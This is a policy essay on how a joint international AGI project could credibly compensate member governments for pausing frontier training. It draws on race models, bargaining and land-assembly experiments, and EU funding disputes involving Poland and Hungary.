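Forethought's plan would protect the model by splitting its encrypted weights among the founders. If this proves technically feasible, nobody could unlock the weights unless two-thirds of the founders, or six out of nine, agreed. Neither the United States nor a dissenting member could unlock them alone, and the dissenter's part would give it bargaining power only if three allies also refused. However, a computer has to decrypt the weights to run the model, and whoever controls that computer may be able to copy them.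 Splitting the weights also would not stop a member from training a new model with what its engineers had learned.

Forethought would also put half of the project's computing power in the United States and half in other founding countries. The founders' kill switches are meant to stop the United States from taking over the data centres once they have produced AGI. A data centre on a member's own soil is probably the firmest guarantee of access, since the host can keep it running even if the United States objects. The switches, however, could also interrupt access. If any of the nine founders could shut everything down alone, and each had a 2% chance a year of doing so by mistake or in a quarrel, the chance of a shutdown would be about 17% a year. Requiring several founders to agree would make accidents rarer but would also make the switch less useful to a member without allies.

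The draft treaty weakens these guarantees by making all of its terms temporary. Members would have to agree on definitive arrangements within five years of developing AGI, or by 2045 if that comes sooner. The other members might therefore be renegotiating the guarantees when the leader least needs their cooperation.

Trading in small steps, as Russia and Ukraine did when they exchanged fuel for warheads in batches, avoids some of this. Computing time suits this method because the project could supply a month of credits for each month that inspectors confirm the member has paused. The project cannot deliver a future model this way, because the member has to pause before the model exists.

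A provider may also have commercial reasons to maintain access. Tech Policy Press noted in 2025 that India was OpenAI's second-largest market, which might give India some leverage over the terms of access. A company would hesitate to cut off that many customers, although its government could order it to.

### When catching up makes a government take more risks

The strongest guarantees give the recipient the chips or weights themselves, which helps it catch up. Whether this makes a race more dangerous depends on how the recipient behaves when it is behind. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states competing to be the first to use a powerful technology. Each state gradually learns more about the technology. At any point it can wait, use a version it understands fairly well, or use the most powerful version it can build. The most powerful version is more likely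 to win but also more likely to cause a disaster that harms both states. "Enmity" measures how bad it is to lose to the other state, with 1 being as bad as a disaster.

A simplified example shows why enmity matters. Suppose a disaster would do 100 units of harm to a state that is behind and will certainly lose if it waits. The state could instead gamble on a version it barely understands, with a 30% chance of winning, a 20% chance of disaster and a 50% chance of losing anyway. If losing does 30 units of harm, gambling does 35 on average, so the state waits. If losing does 80, gambling does only 60 on average, so the state gambles.

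Now suppose the state catches up and has an even chance of winning if it waits. It can also use an equally powerful version that it understands better. This version gives it the same 30% chance of winning at once but only a 2% chance of disaster. Using it is better than waiting, whether the harm from losing is set at 30 or 80.

| Chance that the state's next move causes a disaster | While it is behind | After it catches up |
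|---|---|---|
| Moderate enmity (losing costs 30) | 0%, because it waits | 2% |
| High enmity (losing costs 80) | 20%, because it gambles | 2% |

Narrowing the gap therefore makes a moderate rival compete harder and a bitter rival more careful. The full model has the same pattern, except that a state too far behind to have much chance of winning does not gamble, however much it fears losing. Helping such a state partly catch up can be the most dangerous option, because it becomes capable enough to gamble but not capable enough to be careful. This is a problem for the usual compromise of sharing an AI model one to three generations old. A friendly government would probably use the old model for ordinary purposes, but a hostile one that had been too far behind to compete might gain just enough to gamble.

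Sharing safety research can backfire as well. In one of the paper's examples, with enmity at 0.3, neither state uses its most powerful version if each attempt carries more than about a 20% risk of disaster, and both always use it if the risk is below about 17%. Cutting the risk from 21% to 16% would therefore make a disaster more likely overall, although a much larger cut would make it less likely.

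Other evidence on closing the gap is mixed. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development, as the model predicts for bitter rivals. They also responded to what their opponents had just done. But people playing a game risk much less than governments do. In Emery-Xu, Park and Trager's (2023) model of military technology, states that learn their rivals' capabilities may discover that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and cut safety drastically to win. Access to the project's best AI model would give a government this information, because it could compare that model with its own.

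These models describe races to deploy a technology, so they apply to what might happen after a pause ends or breaks down. They don't support a general rule for or against helping a dissenting member catch up. Helping an ally would probably add a little risk, while helping a bitter rival could reduce the risk a lot if the help closed most of the gap. Stafford and colleagues warn against manipulating the gap based on their results, and suggest that reducing enmity may work better.

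### Sharing the prize before anyone wins it

Members could also reduce the incentive to race by leaving the losers better off. Bova and colleagues study this using the Windfall Clause, the profit-sharing pledge for AI companies. Their model builds on a 2016 paper by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, in which each company gives up speed for safety and the fastest company wins.

Suppose two companies compete, full safety slows a company by one unit of speed, and the leader is 0.2 units faster than its rival. Each regards the other's victory as half as bad as a disaster. The leader then chooses a safety level of 0.2 ÷ 0.5 = 0.4, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster. Now suppose both have pledged to give away about 65% of the prize, and each values the donated share, whichever company wins, at 80% of what it would be worth to keep. Losing is now less bad, so the rival takes fewer risks and the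 leader can choose full safety. The leader's expected payoff rises from 0.40 to 0.87, and the loser's from 0.20 to 0.70.

The model also suggests that companies gain more from such a pledge when the competition is more dangerous. In the climate simulations, by contrast, greater danger made some coalitions harder to hold together. The results differ because the pledge takes effect only if every competitor signs, so nobody can free-ride. Companies that find out who is ahead rarely want to abandon the pledge, though the leader would often prefer a weaker one. A leader so far ahead that it would choose full safety anyway gains nothing from the pledge.

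However, the model assumes that the winner pays. After a safe victory, a winner that kept everything would have 1 instead of 0.87. If both companies thought there was a 50% chance that the winner would pay, the leader would choose a safety level of about 0.55, and the chance of disaster would be 45% instead of zero. Sharing the prize makes a race safer only to the extent that competitors expect the winner to pay. For a joint project, the main advantage of sharing the prize over sharing models is that the money arrives after the race, so a member can't use it to compete.

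### What a recipient could build with its access

Even API access can help a recipient train its own model. The recipient could ask the project's model millions of questions and use the answers as training data, a method called distillation. Dennis and colleagues point out that producing large amounts of high-quality artificial data requires access to a powerful AI system. The recipient could also have the model write code for its researchers. The project could limit the number of requests and look for suspicious patterns, but a government that used the model in its hospitals and tax offices would also send millions of legitimate requests. A recipient that had the weights could also retrain the model and remove its safeguards.

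How well the project can restrict compute credits to existing models depends on what the credits buy. Credits that buy only a model's answers are the easiest to restrict, because the recipient never controls the chips. Credits for time on a platform where the provider has already set up the software are the next easiest. Renting the machines directly gives the recipient much more freedom, and the provider has to infer what they are doing. Training usually keeps thousands of chips exchanging data for weeks, while answering users' questions breaks up into many small jobs, so a provider can often tell them apart, though a determined recipient could try to disguise training by dividing it up. Chips on the recipient's own territory would need restrictions built into the hardware, and Dennis and colleagues say these still require substantial research.

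The size of a grant also matters. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second and is busy 40% of the time does about 1.3 × 10²² operations in a year. Forethought's plan requires permission at 10²⁷ operations, which would take about 80,000 such chips a year to reach. The project could therefore give a small member a few thousand chips without much fear that the member would cross that threshold. The treaty that Scher and colleagues propose requires approval above 10²² operations, which a single chip could reach in under ten months, so even a one-chip grant would need inspection.

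A cap on training compute does not stop all progress, however, because developers can still improve their models with better data and algorithms, as Lennart Finke explains in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*. If better methods halved the compute needed for a given result every year, then after three years a training run at the cap would match one that had originally needed eight times as much compute. Without breaking any rule, a recipient could speed up this progress by using its credits to produce training data and then training at home below the cap. A real pause would also have to restrict what models can do or what researchers may work on. Finke thinks limits on capability may be possible, but says nobody has yet specified any that would withstand attempts to get around them.

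Civilian nuclear power is the best-known case of governments receiving technology in return for restraint. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them, and the treaty supports their access to peaceful nuclear technology. Stafford and Trager see this as a working example of their bargain, although one historian they cite rejects that reading, partly because the United States also helped some countries outside the treaty. Only nine states have nuclear weapons today, but a 2004 United Nations report found that at least 40 had the industry and science to build them at fairly short notice. That ability gave suppliers a reason to keep helping but also made the help risky. Some studies find that states receiving civilian assistance are more likely to pursue weapons, though one of them also finds that joining the treaty makes a weapons programme less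 likely. AI models would be harder to share safely than reactors, because a recipient can copy the weights and keep using them without anything like a reactor's fuel deliveries.

### Who decides when the pause ends

Anyone who could prolong the pause could also delay delivery of a promised future model. Existing treaties offer little guidance. Finke surveyed agreements from the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 to the Paris Agreement and found none that specifies the conditions under which it would end completely. They mainly set out how an unhappy member can leave.

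Finke considers several ways to decide when to relax a limit on training compute. A council of experts could judge whether AI had become safe enough, but governments that disagreed with it might feel they had lost control of their own policy. The limit could be relaxed after a period without AI-related incidents, but someone who wanted to keep the limit could cause an incident on purpose. A fixed date is easy to verify, but companies could spend the months before it preparing to race.

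The paper recommends combining some of these. The agreement would run for five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limit. The signatories would have to accept those conditions. If they could not agree, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A signatory could also leave with four months' notice if extraordinary events justified it. Finke chose four months because a state outside the agreement might be building a frontier data centre, and the fastest one so far took about that long to build.

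Finke has in mind an agreement between NATO countries and China, without a joint project or side payments. Promises of future access would be weaker if a joint project adopted the same timetable. At a 5% discount rate, a model worth 100 when delivered in five years is worth about 78 today, even if delivery is certain. A two-year extension lowers that to 71, and a 50% chance of default halves either figure. The leading member might also find a reason to give notice of withdrawal shortly before the model was due, and would then owe nothing unless its obligation survived withdrawal. A dissenting member could collect credits for years and then leave with four months' notice.

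### How the payments compare

| Payment | Could the recipient rely on it? | Could it help the recipient race? |
|---|---|---|
| Cash in instalments | For the next instalment, but less for later ones | Indirectly, since money buys chips and staff |
| Shares in the project | As long as the leader respects property rights | Very little before profits arrive, unless it can sell them |
| Credits for answers from existing models | Month by month, if deliveries match the pause | Somewhat, through training data and help with research |
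| Chips on its own territory | Yes, once they arrive | A great deal, unless limits in the hardware work |
| API access to existing models | Only while the provider allows it | Somewhat, mainly through distillation |
| Weights of existing models | Yes, permanently | A great deal, and nobody can undo it |
| Access to future models | Least of all, unless members share control of the weights and machines | Little through a restricted API, a great deal with the weights |

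For a government that mainly fears economic losses, monthly credits and cash in escrow come closest to being both credible and safe. Escrow matters because later instalments would otherwise depend on the donors' budgets, as the cut in new money for the ozone fund in November 2026 showed.

A government that fears military defeat would find these payments credible but inadequate. It would want the next model, or enough chips to build one, and would believe the offer only if it held part of the system. The other members could make this fairly safe with a close ally by keeping the weights split and inspecting the data centres. They would have to help a bitter rival either most of the way to the frontier or hardly at all, and either choice would be hard to reverse if they had misjudged how the rival would behave.

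## Which payment rules leave less to gain from dissent

Even if a member trusts a payment and cannot misuse it, the payment may encourage dissent if governments get it by objecting. Other governments would then have reason to hold out, exaggerate their losses or enlarge their programmes. Members can weaken these incentives through their payment and voting rules. Economists have tested some of these rules in experiments with students. The European Union, which often needs every government's consent, has tried others with billions of euros at stake.

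### One formula for every member

In the earlier three-member example, C needs 18 to stay in the pause and could get up to 39 if A and B negotiate with it privately. Suppose instead that the project's charter sets a fixed payment to every member for each chip the pause leaves idle. C then receives the same amount whether it supports the pause, opposes it or signs last, so it gains nothing by dissenting. It can still argue for a higher rate, but the payers would have to give that rate to everyone, which makes them more likely to refuse.

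A formula also pays governments that would have paused without payment. Suppose eight of ten members would pause unpaid and the other two need 10 each. Private deals would cost 20, while paying everyone 10 would cost 100. If all ten shared that cost equally, each would pay in 10 and get 10 back, leaving the two reluctant members no better off. Payments therefore have to depend on something that members have in different amounts, such as idle chips. The formula will not cover losses that nobody can measure, such as a weaker military position.

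Some governments may be powerful enough to insist on more. A lump sum paid when they sign still rewards hard bargaining, but Kerr recommends it over a special rate because a special rate would distort how much each country does.

### Prices declared in advance

If members settle the terms when they found the project, nobody yet knows who will object. The economists Plassmann and Tideman proposed a way to get landowners to value their land honestly at a similar stage, before they know whether a developer will want it. Each owner declares a price, pays tax on it and must sell to a developer who offers it.

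In a joint project, each member could declare how much it would lose from a pause and pay a premium on that figure. Suppose the chance of a pause is one in five. A member that declares a loss of 15 pays a premium of 3 and receives 15 if the pause happens. If it declares 25, it pays 2 more in premium for a one-in-five chance of receiving 10 more, so it gains nothing on average by exaggerating. Exaggerating also makes the pause more expensive and therefore less likely, and if there is no pause, the member has paid the higher premium and receives no compensation.

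The premium has to match the real chance of a pause. A government that saw worrying test results before the others would want to raise its declared losses at once, so the charter would have to fix declarations for a year or more. A member whose losses grew in the meantime would get too little compensation.

DeSantis, McCarter and Winn tested the idea on 210 students in *Land Assembly without Eminent Domain* (2018). In each negotiation, one buyer wanted four properties, each owned by a different player and worth about $7.60 to its owner in real money. In the first version, ordinary bargaining, the buyer had up to five rounds to make offers and lost part of its earnings with each extra round. In the second, sellers who kept their property paid tax on the highest offer they had rejected. In the third, sellers declared prices under a tax like Plassmann and Tideman's, and a computer bought all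 four properties if the total was low enough. Each version had thirty negotiations.

| | Ordinary bargaining | Tax on rejected offers | Tax on declared prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 75 | 75 | 60 |
| Sellers who held out for more than their property was worth to them | 48.3% | 51.7% | 94.2% |
| Average amount they held out for, in real money | $3.25 | $1.60 | $4.46, or $2.52 without one extreme group |

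Taxing rejected offers halved the amount that sellers held out for, but about as many sellers still held out. Nearly everyone who had to declare a price overstated it. The players' chat messages suggest that few understood the tax and that most just wanted to sell at a profit. Both taxes still raised the share of purchases that succeeded by more than half.

A later chapter, *Laboratory Experiments of Land Assembly Without Eminent Domain* (DeSantis, McCarter and Winn, 2022), reports less encouraging results. It compares groups under such taxes with a control group whose declared prices did not affect their tax, and calls the improvements "statistically insignificant or transitory". Finance ministries would understand the premium better than students did, but they might also be better at colluding. I would not make a pause depend on declared prices alone.

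### Monthly payments for restraint that inspectors confirm

If the other governments pay a member for objecting, its best move is to object. If they instead pay it for each month in which inspectors confirm that it has stopped training, it gets the same amount whether it voted for or against the pause. This rule too pays members that would have complied anyway, and it covers only what inspectors can see. It also needs a cut-off date for eligible chips, like the ozone fund's cut-off date for factories.

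Paying in instalments gives C something to lose if it breaks the pause. Its 18 comes to 3 a month over six months. C would forfeit 9 if it restarted at the beginning of month four, but only 3 at the beginning of month six, when the others may be easiest to overtake because they have held back. The payers could instead pay 1 a month and hold back 12 until the end, so that restarting in month six would cost C 13. But C would then have to trust them with most of its money and would probably ask for escrow.

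### Closing dates and simultaneous offers

When talks have no end date, a government that opposes the pause can refuse one offer and wait for the next. A deadline makes refusal riskier, but it can also prevent deals that would otherwise have gone through. *An Experimental Study of the Holdout Problem in a Multilateral Bargaining Game* (Cadigan, Schmitt and colleagues, 2009) compared single-round with multi-round bargaining. Both sides opened more aggressively when they had several rounds, though less so when delay cost them money. Nearly all the multi-round deals eventually went through, so players did better overall than in a single round.

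A closing date is also hard to believe, because A and B would still gain 40 together if C agreed to stay the day after it. An offer that shrinks may be more credible than one that disappears. A and B could offer 24 in the first week, 21 in the second and 18 from then on. A member that needs 18 would do best to accept at once, so A and B would get a quick answer but pay 6 more than the member needs.

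The payers should also make their offers to everyone on the same day. Swope, Schmitt and colleagues (2010), in *Contracts, Behavior, and the Land-Assembly Problem*, found that sellers bargained more aggressively, and took longer, when the buyer dealt with them one at a time. Most sellers wanted to go first, even though in theory the last to sign does best. When one seller earned more, it was the first to bargain, under contracts that required the buyer to pay that seller even if the second refused. The experiment had only two sellers, who knew each other's values and lost nothing by waiting, so it does not refute the theory, but it suggests that which seller has the advantage depends on the contract.

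### A set number of signatures

A pause could be made conditional on enough governments signing. If too few signed, no government would have to pause and the payers would owe nothing. Swope and colleagues found that contracts without such a condition led to more delay and more failed deals.

The number of signatures required for a pause affects how much a government can gain by refusing. If all nine members of a project must sign, each has a veto. Suppose each member independently has a 90% chance of signing. One member's refusal is decisive if the other eight all sign, which happens 43% of the time. If seven signatures are enough, its refusal is decisive only when exactly six of the others sign, which happens 15% of the time, so it can expect less for its consent. However, up to two governments could then stay out and benefit from the others' restraint.

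Members may also hesitate to sign because they expect the others to hesitate. Suppose a pause needs two of three governments to sign, is worth 10 to each and costs each signatory 4. A government that expects nobody else to sign has no reason to sign, so the pause can fail even though all three want it. A refund bonus solves this by paying each signatory a bonus of, say, 3 if too few others join, and nobody has to pay the bonus if enough sign.

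Marginal Revolution's *Breaking Ground* (2026) describes a test of this idea with players who each owned one part of a larger project. By the second half of the sessions, the bonus had increased sales by 35%, and groups reached the required number of sellers nearly twice as often. The bonus does not stop free-riding, because a government that expects both others to sign still gets 10 by staying out and only 6 by joining. A government that wanted no pause could also sign, persuade the others to refuse, and collect the bonus.

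Experiments on public goods, which benefit people whether or not they contribute, resemble a pause more closely than land sales do. McGinty, Milam and Gelves (2012) tested a rule for dividing a coalition's gains among its members in *Coalition Stability in Public Goods Provision*. In the treaty models, such rules give each member at least what it could get by leaving. This removes the reason to leave, but a member can still raise its share by increasing what it could get outside the coalition.

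In *On the Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods*, Dannenberg, Lange and Sturm (2010) found that few players joined a coalition that required them to do whatever was best for the group. Cooperation improved a lot when each member proposed a minimum contribution and the lowest proposal became binding. Governments could set the length of a pause this way. More might join, but the pause would be only as long as the least willing member proposed, and a two-week pause might be useless. In another set of experiments, contributions rose significantly when the coalition could form only if everyone joined, which supports a high participation threshold when no government is actively opposed.

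### Majority votes

Under unanimity, a project can pause only if its most reluctant member agrees. If nine governments each independently have an 80% chance of approving a pause, all nine will approve only 13% of the time, but at least six will do so 91% of the time. In practice, their views would not be independent, because they would all see the same test results, but the difference would still be large. Under a majority rule, a lone dissenter cannot block a pause, so the others have no need to pay for its vote.

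An outvoted government may still refuse to comply, and governments that expect to lose votes may never join. In Buchanan and Tullock's theory, requiring a larger majority protects people from decisions that harm them but makes any decision harder to reach. Inspired by this theory, Hoffer and Niederjohn (2025) let groups choose their own voting rule in *An experimental investigation of the calculus of consent*. When other experimenters had coalitions decide unanimously, by qualified majority or by simple majority, players were about equally well off under all three rules, and unanimity produced relatively large coalitions.

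Land experiments also give some reason to doubt that overriding holdouts helps. In one, groups lost 18.8% of the possible gains when the buyer needed every seller's consent and 19.4% when the buyer could force a sale, because forced sales led to expensive disputes over the price. When every seller had to consent, much of the loss came from buyers who offered too little. DeSantis and colleagues also cite a 2015 experiment by Kitchens and Roomets in which forced sales did no better than contracts that took effect only if all four sellers agreed. A project with good contracts might therefore gain less from majority rule than the voting arithmetic suggests.

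None of these players had much at stake. The students in the 2018 experiment earned an average of $23.89, they faced no voters or generals, and nobody could start a rival project. But an experimenter knows what each property is worth to its owner and can measure holding out exactly, which nobody can do with a government. The results can show that a rule can fail even in easy conditions, or whether it makes people more or less likely to hold out, but they are of very little use for estimating how much a government would demand for its security.

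### Coal money for Poland

The European Union's decisions have much higher stakes but no control group. Most of its laws need the support of at least 15 of the 27 members, representing at least 65% of the population (a qualified majority). Foreign policy, new members and the long-term budget require unanimity, and national leaders usually set climate targets by consensus.

Poland, which gets much of its electricity from coal, has often used dissent to its advantage. From 2013, most power companies in the EU had to buy allowances for their carbon emissions, but some poorer members could give allowances to their power companies for free. Poland could hand out about 400 million by 2019 if its companies invested a matching amount in modernisation. The European Court of Auditors later found that much of the investment in Poland and several other countries had gone into improving coal-fired plants.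 The EU had made the free allowances conditional on investment without requiring countries to burn less coal.

A payment formula removes the reward for dissent only if members write it before anyone objects. EU leaders wrote one partly in response to Poland, which threatened in 2014 to veto the EU's climate target for 2030. Under the formula, members with incomes below 60% of the EU average could keep giving power companies free emissions allowances, and a new Modernisation Fund would help them upgrade their energy systems. Countries that had made no threat benefited too, but Poland was due about 43% of the fund.

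The EU later tried the opposite approach. In 2019 Poland alone refused to commit to climate neutrality by 2050. In July 2020, EU leaders agreed that a member without that commitment would get only half its share of the Just Transition Fund, which helps coal regions. Poland was the largest recipient, with an allocation of almost €4 billion, so continuing to refuse would cost it nearly €2 billion. That December it accepted a tougher target for 2030, but it also won further assurances about money, so it is hard to say whether the threatened loss or the assurances persuaded it.

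### Hungary's €10 billion

In December 2022 the European Commission, the EU's executive, approved ten spending programmes for Hungary but suspended the payments until Hungary met conditions on matters such as the independence of its courts. Separately, member governments suspended 55% of the EU's commitments to three programmes over corruption and other rule-of-law concerns, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission considers that Hungary has not sufficiently addressed breaches*.

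On 13 December 2023, the European Commission decided that Hungary had met the conditions on its courts, which made it eligible for about €10.2 billion in EU funds. EU leaders met the next day to decide whether to open membership talks with Ukraine. Hungary's prime minister, Viktor Orbán, had opposed this for months, but he left the room while the other 26 agreed. That night he blocked €50 billion in aid for Ukraine, but he agreed to it seven weeks later.

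The Commission said Hungary had carried out the required judicial reforms. Members of the European Parliament called the release of funds a bargaining chip, according to Casert's *EU parliament opens a court case over the decision to release funds* (Associated Press), and Parliament sued. In February 2026, Advocate General Tamara Ćapeta, who advises the EU's top court, recommended annulling the decision. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Advocate General’s Opinion in Case C-225/24* (2026), the Commission had allowed payment before some of the reforms were in force or in use, and had given no reasons for departing from its own conditions. But Ćapeta found too little support for the claim that the Commission had misused its powers. The opinion does not bind the judges.

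Orbán's supporters made the opposite complaint. The European Conservative's *EU Court Says Hungary Funds Were Unlawfully Released in 2023* presents the opinion as a way to pressure Hungary weeks before its April 2026 election.

The timing makes the critics' suspicion of a deal reasonable but does not prove it. If there was a deal, it was a poor one, because Orbán gave up one objection and immediately used another. Either way, other governments could conclude that a veto helps to release money. Ćapeta's reasoning would give them less reason to think so, because conditions fixed in advance would bind the payer as well as the recipient, and the Commission could not release money early to please a government whose vote it needed.

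The other members have also found ways to act without Hungary. In September 2026 the Court of Justice of the European Union (2026) dismissed Hungary's challenge to the use of revenues from frozen Russian assets for Ukraine.

Hungary's voters then elected a new government under Péter Magyar, which took office in May 2026 and quickly passed laws against corruption. Daniel Freund, a German Green who had criticised the 2023 payment, visited Budapest with two other members of the European Parliament. He wrote in *Ungarn erfüllt Bedingungen für Freigabe von EU-Milliarden* (2026) that the reforms largely meet the conditions, though it remains to be seen how they work in practice. In October the EU lifted the corruption-related suspension and freed €4.2 billion, according to Euronews' *EU ends anti-corruption funding curbs on Hungary, freeing €4.2bn* (2026).

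On 20 November the Commission said Hungary had met all but one of the conditions for another €10 billion from the EU's pandemic recovery fund. Euronews' *Commission partially clears Hungary’s €10bn cash on rule of law* (2026) quotes sources who expect the penalty for the unmet condition to be "minimal". Payment by results should work this way, with a small deduction for a small failure. But freezing the money for more than three years had not made the previous government comply, and a pause could not wait for an election to bring in a more cooperative one.

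### A project with only weeks to decide

Suppose a safety test alarms most members of a joint project six weeks before a training run is due to reach a dangerous level. If training continues during the talks, every week of delay helps the governments that oppose a pause. The most useful rule would therefore let a majority order a 30-day halt before anyone discusses money. C loses 2.5 a month in a full pause, so it would then lose by delaying the talks. Supporters of a pause might abuse this power, so the charter could limit them to one such halt a year.

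The project's staff could calculate every member's payment from the chips inspectors had recorded before the test, and send all the offers on the same day. Members would have two weeks to accept, with a small extra sum for answering within the first week. Monthly payments would start when inspectors confirmed that training had stopped, and would end automatically if it resumed.

This might still leave C short. If C is entitled to 12 for its idle chips but needs another 6 for a loss of military position, it will refuse, and so will any other member with the same worry. The majority could add a clause requiring that any extra payment to one government also go to others in the same position. If three governments, including C, were in that position, giving C its 6 would cost 18. The clause would make it easier for the majority to refuse a holdout, but also harder to help a member whose fear is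 genuine.

The signature rule has a similar gap. Seven of nine signatures might be enough if the other two members have no frontier programme, but not if one of them could finish the dangerous model alone.

If a project's charter had none of these rules, the payers could still decide on their own to make simultaneous offers, set a closing date and pay by the month. Agreeing on a formula or a new voting rule would be much harder, since every government would already know whether it stood to gain or lose. The EU has had this difficulty for years. Its treaties let leaders replace unanimity with majority voting in many areas, but only by a unanimous decision.
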